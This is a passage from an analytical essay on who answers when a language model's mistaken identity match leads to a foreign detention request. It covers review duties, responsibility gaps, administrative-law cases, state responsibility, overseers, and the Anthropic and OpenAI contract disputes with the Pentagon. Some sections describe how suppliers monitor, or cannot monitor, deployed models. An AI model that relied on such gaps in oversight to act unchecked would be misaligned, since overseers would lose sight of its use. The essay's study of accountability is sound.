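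To correct a claim it has already sent, the service needs a list of every recipient, and it should ask each of them to confirm the correction and pass it on. It should also correct its own files, or a language model that later summarises them may repeat the claim. An expiry time is a useful backup, but it can't force a partner to delete its copy. The service should assume it may never be able to retract an accusation completely, which is another reason to check the wording before sending it.

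### What the receiving country must check

The airport police can start by checking R.'s identity. They have the passport, which the sending service may never have seen, and can compare its number, date of birth and original spelling of the name with the details in the request. If the request contains only a name, the police should ask for another identifying detail before they arrest anyone.

They then need a legal reason of their own. In El-Masri's case, the Court emphasised that there was no extradition request, arrest warrant or court order. Even a red notice doesn't oblige a country to arrest anyone, so Kanetake argues that the arresting state remains fully responsible for respecting the person's rights. In practice, she notes, officials readily treat an Interpol listing as sufficient grounds for detention. An unsupported sentence from a foreign intelligence service should be given even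 less weight. The police should ask the service which facts about R. would justify an arrest under their law. If it doesn't answer before their power to hold R. for questioning runs out, they should let R. go.

If they do detain R., they should record the time and reason, allow R. to contact a lawyer and the embassy, and bring R. before a judge promptly. These steps protect R.'s rights and can expose mistakes that the sending service couldn't find. The embassy can confirm a passport. R. can quickly explain a family joke about sweets, but only if told at least the substance of the accusation.

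Before handing R. to another country, the authorities must decide whether R. would face a real risk of torture there, considering both general conditions in that country and R.'s own circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights judged Macedonia by what it knew *or ought to have known*, and public reports had already described how the United States treated terrorism suspects. A receiving state therefore can't excuse itself by saying the request didn't mention the risk.

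The Court also noted that Macedonia had not sought any assurances about El-Masri's treatment. Such assurances are more reliable if someone can visit the prisoner to check that the other government keeps them. If they aren't credible, the ban on sending anyone to face torture still applies. The sending service should also consider the risk of torture before it sends a request.

### Whether disclosure reveals too much

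Services may object that a frank request would reveal their methods to their enemies. If the armed group learned that a model was translating its messages, it could switch to slang that models misread, or plant misleading text. The receiving government might also leak the request or use it to identify an informant. These concerns are serious, especially when that government is hostile to the people named in the file.

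But the form doesn't require the name of the model, the intercepted words or the number of phones under surveillance. The group would learn very little from the statement "Software matched the names, and nobody has confirmed the match", since the heads of the CIA and MI6 have said publicly that their agencies use AI. It would usually learn more from the accusation itself. If a message says that R. agreed on Tuesday to carry a package, the group will know that someone was listening, whether or not software did the translation.

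Under the defence lawyers' proposals for Interpol, a government that can't disclose a sensitive document should provide a summary. If it refuses even that without very convincing reasons, the Commission should give the document very little weight. A receiving country could treat secret intelligence the same way. The sending service might also show the evidence to a security-cleared judge in the receiving country, though this takes time and not every country has such a procedure.

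Some evidence will remain too sensitive to summarise for a particular partner. If the service asked that partner to detain someone on trust, the partner's police and judges would have a conclusion they couldn't test, as Macedonia did. The service can still ask the airport police to compare R.'s passport with a name and a date of birth without accusing R. of anything.

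## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the service had sent the model's draft without a proper review, and R. had spent a month in a foreign cell before anyone compared the names. R. would want to know who was responsible. The duty officer who ran the model could blame the reviewer, the reviewer could blame the deciding officer, and all three could blame the head of the service, the minister or the company that supplied the model. Some of them would be partly right, because "responsible" can mean several things.

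### Four kinds of accountability

At a minimum, someone who knows the file has to explain what the service did and why, either to R. or to an overseer with the clearance to hear it. Individuals can be disciplined or criminally punished only for personal fault, such as carelessness or, for most serious crimes, knowledge or recklessness. The state may owe R. compensation and corrected records, and a court can often order these without finding that any official behaved badly. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, anyone whose detention breached Article 5 has an enforceable right to compensation. The minister is politically responsible and answers to parliament for how the service works, even if the minister had never heard of R.

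A British case shows that a government can apologise and pay for its part in a detention without any court punishing anyone. In 2004 the CIA flew Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Muammar Gaddafi, and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, to Libya after British intelligence had helped to reveal where they were. Prosecutors decided in 2016 that they had too little evidence to charge any British official. In 2018 the prime minister apologised to the couple, and the government paid Boudchar £500,000.

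People who write about AI often don't distinguish between these kinds. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that many call for human oversight without stating which human reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. They also warn against substituting liability for accountability, since liability can become "punishment without proof".

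### What each candidate could have known

| Candidate | What they could have known | What they could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | The question put to the model; that nobody had checked the match | A leading question; a file without the original messages |
| Reviewer | Whatever the file and the available time allowed | Approval of this request |
| Deciding officer | Whether a real review had taken place | The sending of this request |
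| Head of service | Error rates, workloads and the results of planted tests | A process that lets such requests through |
| Minister | That the service used models for this work, and under what rules | The absence of a rule requiring review |
| Model supplier | How often the model failed in tests, but usually nothing about R. | Sales without warnings about known weaknesses |

Only the people listed at the top of the table could have caught the mistake about R., but those further down were better placed to see that such mistakes kept happening. In the earlier example of planted errors, reviewers caught only 8 of the 20 files that mixed up two people. A head of service who read that result and changed nothing would deserve more blame for R.'s month in prison than a reviewer who missed one bad match.

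The table leaves out the integrator, a company that may matter as much as the supplier. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider, which trains the model, from the integrator, which connects the model to databases and builds the screen that staff use. If R.'s assessment showed a guessed match as fact, the integrator may have designed the page that way.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

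The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and predict its behaviour. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will do after training, so it would be unjust to blame either of them for harm that nobody foresaw.

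The argument depends on how exact the prediction has to be. Everyone involved could have known that models confuse people with similar names, even though nobody at the service could have predicted that the model would confuse R. with the owner of a second phone. We blame someone who drives with faulty brakes even though they can't predict which pedestrian the car will hit.

A smaller gap remains. Suppose R. and the real courier had the same name in the original script and the same date of birth, two careful reviewers had both approved the request, and the service had tested the model properly. Then the arrest might be nobody's fault. That would be a good reason to discipline no one, but R. would still have lost a month. The state could owe R. an explanation and compensation, because neither has to depend on finding someone to punish.

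### The reviewer with two minutes

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite outcome, in which the wrong person takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can protect it by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on their control panel had gone out when the system sent the command to close it.

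A reviewer with 240 files in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each. A fresh review of R.'s file takes at least two hours. In two minutes, the reviewer could read the assessment and perhaps open one source. They could not have read the visa application that cleared R., because it arrived in the fifth hour.

Somebody chose to give the reviewer two minutes, so Matthias's argument would be wrong to suggest that nobody is to blame here. As Elish's argument describes, the reviewer would probably be blamed, because the reviewer's signature is on the file. The decision about workload is in a budget document, and it may be that no investigator of R.'s case thinks to request it.

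When a hurried reviewer misses an error, the miss is also poor evidence that the reviewer was careless. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reviewer in five is careless, and that with two minutes per file, careful reviewers miss 80% of mistaken identities and careless ones miss 95%. After a miss, the chance that the reviewer was careless rises only from 20% to about 23%. If reviewers instead have three hours per file, and careful ones miss 10% while careless ones miss 80%, a miss raises that chance to about 67%. An investigator therefore has to know the working conditions before drawing any conclusion about the reviewer.

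Blame for missing an error is fair only if the reviewer could have discovered it, could have acted on it, and did less than a careful person would have done. For a detention request, that means:

1. The reviewer had the original material, a linguist if one was needed, and enough time to use both.
2. The reviewer could refuse without being punished for it.
3. Careful colleagues usually catch this kind of error under the same conditions, which the service can find out by planting some.

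The reviewer with two minutes does not meet the first condition, and therefore probably not the third. They may still have done something wrong. If they signed a statement that they had read the original messages, they lied, and the service can discipline them. They also had some duty to tell a manager that two minutes was too short, if complaining was safe. But whoever set the limit after hearing that complaint is more to blame.

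The conditions of a review can also count against the reviewer. An officer who had three hours, a linguist and the power to refuse, but approved the request after two minutes, can fairly be held responsible for the decision.

### The Carltona principle

Administrative law has long had to settle whose decision it is when one person considers a case and the decision is issued in another's name. In Britain the leading case is *Carltona* (1943), about a wartime order requisitioning a factory. The law gave such powers to ministers, but the court accepted that officials could act for them, since ministers could not consider every factory themselves. According to FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' slides, the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister is responsible for it.

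The principle keeps political responsibility with the minister however junior the official who does the work, but it may not make a model's decision the minister's. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) said that a power which passes by implication from a minister to an official can't be assumed to pass to an automated system. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, explains that officials aren't ordinary delegates under *Carltona*, because the law treats each of them as the minister's alter ego. A language model seems hard to fit into that role, since a minister can question or discipline an official but not a program.

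If a model only assists an official, the difficulty may disappear. Sales thought such a system could be lawful if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He also recalled a case in which the Home Secretary unlawfully acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. On this view, a two-minute approval could make a decision unlawful even if the person really was a courier. But these rules developed for powers that Parliament gives to named officials, and a private message to a foreign service might not use such a power.

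Some decisions must be made by a particular official personally. In the 1970s the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, under an order for detaining suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland. He was convicted of trying to escape. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* that the Secretary of State had to consider each detainee's case personally, and that *Carltona* did not allow a junior minister to do it. Adams's detention had therefore been unlawful, and the court quashed his convictions.

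The government thinks the court was wrong. Its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill would treat a junior minister's order as the Secretary of State's own. In an answer published by the UK Parliament, the government acknowledges that one effect would be to prevent compensation for Adams and others like him. The bill was still before Parliament in May 2026, when a minister defended these clauses in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government has a reason to protect *Carltona*, because ministers can't run a department without it. But the dispute also shows that a state can remove its own liability decades after the detention.

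Australia's immigration minister had a personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant. Daly, who discusses the Adams judgment in *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), describes in a later article how junior officials screened requests to use this power, so that some never reached the minister. In *Davis* (2023), the High Court of Australia held that this screening was unlawful because it left officials to make a judgement that the law reserved for the minister. A model that selects which travellers a deciding officer hears about does similar screening, although most intelligence work doesn't involve a power reserved for one person.

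### When an automated letter is not a decision

Unlike *Carltona*, where someone had made a decision, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that nobody had read before it went out.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to waive the interest. After talking to him and his accountant, a tax officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed interest.

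All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The tax office had therefore made no decision and was free to make one later.

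Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and that the law had to keep up. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. In his view, an agency should not be able to disown such a letter on the ground that the official had something else in mind. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, treats the case as a test of whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible, modern meaning of "decision".

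If an officer sent the draft about R. unread, a government could use the majority's reasoning to argue that nobody reached a conclusion about R., so there is no decision for a court to review. The less attention the officer had paid, the stronger this argument would be. It might still fail, because an officer who clicks "approve" on a message headed "request to detain" has presumably concluded something, and R. could challenge the detention itself without identifying a decision behind it. The majority was also interpreting one power in a tax law. Even so, Kerr's approach is safer for detention because it holds a service to what it sends.

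### When one state answers for another's arrest

A state's responsibility under international law depends little on which official made the mistake. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 treat the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own, even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions. A service couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the model, since the officer who sent the message was acting for the state.

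The arrest is the act of the state whose police carry it out. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the state that sent the request is also responsible if it aids or assists a wrongful act, knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and would itself be breaking the law by doing the same thing. In 2007 the International Court of Justice treated this rule as customary law. Under the commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act, and lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply that requirement.

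The requirement of knowledge gives a service an incentive not to review the file. A service that reviewed R.'s file would know that it had no grounds for the request, while one that forwarded the draft without review could say that it believed what the model wrote. Some lawyers argue that deliberately avoiding the truth should count as knowing it. Even where Article 16 does not apply, a state can be responsible for breaking its own obligations, as Malta was when it requested an arrest on an invalid warrant.

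All of this is hard to enforce. The victim's own government normally has to bring a claim between states, and R.'s government may be the one that sent the message. Human rights courts accept claims from individuals, but only against states that have joined the relevant treaty, and usually only after the person has tried the national courts.

### Why R. may never get an answer

R.'s first obstacle in national courts would be secrecy. The American government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit, and sometimes to end the lawsuit, as it did with Khaled El-Masri's. British courts can hold closed hearings in which a judge sees the secret evidence and a security-cleared advocate represents the claimant's interests. The advocate normally can't discuss that evidence with the claimant, so R. would have no chance to explain the joke about the sweets.

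The next obstacle is immunity. Courts generally refuse to hear claims against foreign governments for official acts, so R. couldn't expect to sue the sending state in the country that made the arrest. R. would have to use the sending state's own courts, which may be reluctant to judge what a foreign police force did. The British government relied on that reluctance in the Belhaj case, but the Supreme Court rejected its argument in 2017. The couple received their apology 14 years after the flight.

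The greatest obstacle may be that the detained person does not know how the decision was made. Daly recounts that Adams learned of the doubts about his detention only from government papers that a rule had kept closed for 30 years. R. might know about the arrest but not the message behind it, or know about the message but not suspect that a model wrote it. Even an archive opened decades later would show the model's part only if the service had kept the prompt and the original output.

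### What outside overseers can examine

Since R. can't see the file, someone else has to read it on R.'s behalf. Most democracies have bodies that can read secret files, but these bodies differ in what they may examine and what they can do about what they find.

| Country | Main bodies | What they can examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Tribunal | Use of surveillance powers; the rules on detainees held abroad; complaints | The commissioner inspects and reports; the tribunal can award compensation |
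| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | National security work in any federal department | Make findings and non-binding recommendations |
| Netherlands | Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | Whether both services act lawfully; complaints | Report to ministers and parliament; decide complaints with binding effect |
| New Zealand | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Legality and propriety of both services' work | Make recommendations |
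| United States | Inspectors general and congressional committees | The programmes of the agencies they oversee | Report; Congress can also change laws and budgets |

The Canadian agency suits R.'s case best in one respect, because it can follow a piece of information from an intelligence service to the police to a foreign ministry. That matters when one office made the mistake and another sent the message. The agency must also review each year how departments apply a law against sharing information when doing so would create a substantial risk of mistreatment abroad, but it can't order anyone to act. The British tribunal can issue orders, and R. could complain to it without proving that a British service was involved. If R. lost, though, the tribunal would not normally reveal whether a service had held any information about R.

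None of these bodies can demand a foreign partner's files. If the partner's model had produced the match, an overseer in R.'s case could review only its own country's records.

Overseers have published little on how services use AI. New Zealand's Inspector-General surveyed laws, policies and public information in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), and planned a second report on what the country's two services actually do. The Dutch committee reported in 2022 on automated tools for searching public sources, which is similar to part of the work on R.'s file. In December 2024 the US Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work. It found that commercial products may contain AI without the FBI knowing. An agency that doesn't know a product contains AI can't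 tell an overseer, or R., that a model was involved.

These reports examine rules and tools, but none traces a model's output to an individual's arrest. To do that, an overseer would have to find the right files, and a service that sends hundreds of messages a month may not mark which ones began with a model. A simple register of AI-assisted detention requests would let an inspector choose a sample. Keeping it would take little extra work, because the service has to record the model's use in each file anyway.

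### What a supplier can see

A model's supplier may know a great deal about its customers or almost nothing, depending on where the model runs. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that OpenAI could read what a Chinese law enforcement official typed into ChatGPT, and banned the account after finding descriptions of a campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. In much the same way, Anthropic found the Chinese and Malian users described earlier.

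A developer may have less control over a model used on classified systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model that American defence and intelligence customers use. Anthropic can't see their prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once they have deployed it. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic can therefore limit what the military does with Claude only by contract.

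A supplier in this position can answer for what it told the service beforehand, but not for the decision about R. If its own tests showed that the model often confused names transliterated from a certain language, it should have passed those results on. It should also warn customers when a new version performs differently.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model without the restrictions.

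Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company. Less than a week later, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

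Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

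On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

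Neither court had to decide whether a company *should* set such limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

### Should a company set limits?

The government's case is partly about democracy, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of an AI company. It is also about reliability. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. As examples, Michael said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

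The executive's question worried the Pentagon because commanders can't plan an operation around a tool that its maker might withdraw partway through. Anthropic answered that it had no objection to how the military had used Claude in that operation, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop that use. The telephone call is a stronger example, because requiring officers to call a private company during an emergency would give the company a part in the decision without making it answerable for the outcome.

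Anthropic's first argument was that it knows its own product. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from an attempt to second-guess military expertise. The people who tested a model are well placed to say whether it is too unreliable to choose whom to kill. The company also argued that legislators hadn't anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law, so "all lawful uses" might permit things they had never considered. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

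Judge Henderson, who dissented in the Washington case, worried that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk a national security label too. CCIA, a technology trade association, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

A supplier should be able to state before a sale what its model can't safely do and refuse customers who want to use it that way, and a government should be able to buy elsewhere. But a supplier's terms are a weak way to protect people like R. Anthropic's two limits would not have covered R., because R. may not be American and nobody proposed to kill R. A company can also drop its limits in the next contract, and NSPM-11 now pushes agencies towards suppliers that accept the government's terms. A law requiring human review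 would apply equally to customers of every supplier, and a legislature would have to defend it in public.

### OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump cut off Anthropic. The Decoder notes that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected, and also relied on technical safeguards. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three things OpenAI won't allow. Two resemble Anthropic's limits. The third is the use of its technology for high-stakes automated decisions, which could in principle include asking for someone's arrest.

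The published contract is narrower than that promise. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law, regulation or department policy. The clause therefore protects R. only if another rule already requires a person to approve detention requests, and NSPM-11 doesn't explicitly contain one. And if an officer signs the model's draft after two minutes, the Pentagon could say that the officer made the decision, so the system had not assumed it.

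OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when the parties signed, so that later changes can't loosen them. If the same were true of the rules on high-stakes decisions, the contract might preserve the 2024 framework's requirement of human consideration or oversight, which was still in force that February. But the published wording gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons, so this reading is uncertain.

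OpenAI also kept more ability to check how its model is used. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software there, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. This might let it notice an officer approving hundreds of detention requests in a day, which Anthropic could not have seen. It would also make OpenAI more answerable, since it couldn't later claim that it had no way of knowing about such use.

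In March 2026 the parties added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That agreement could include a stronger clause, such as one requiring a person to read the original evidence before anyone requests a detention. If an agency broke that clause, OpenAI could end the contract. R. is not a party to the contract and probably could not enforce it.
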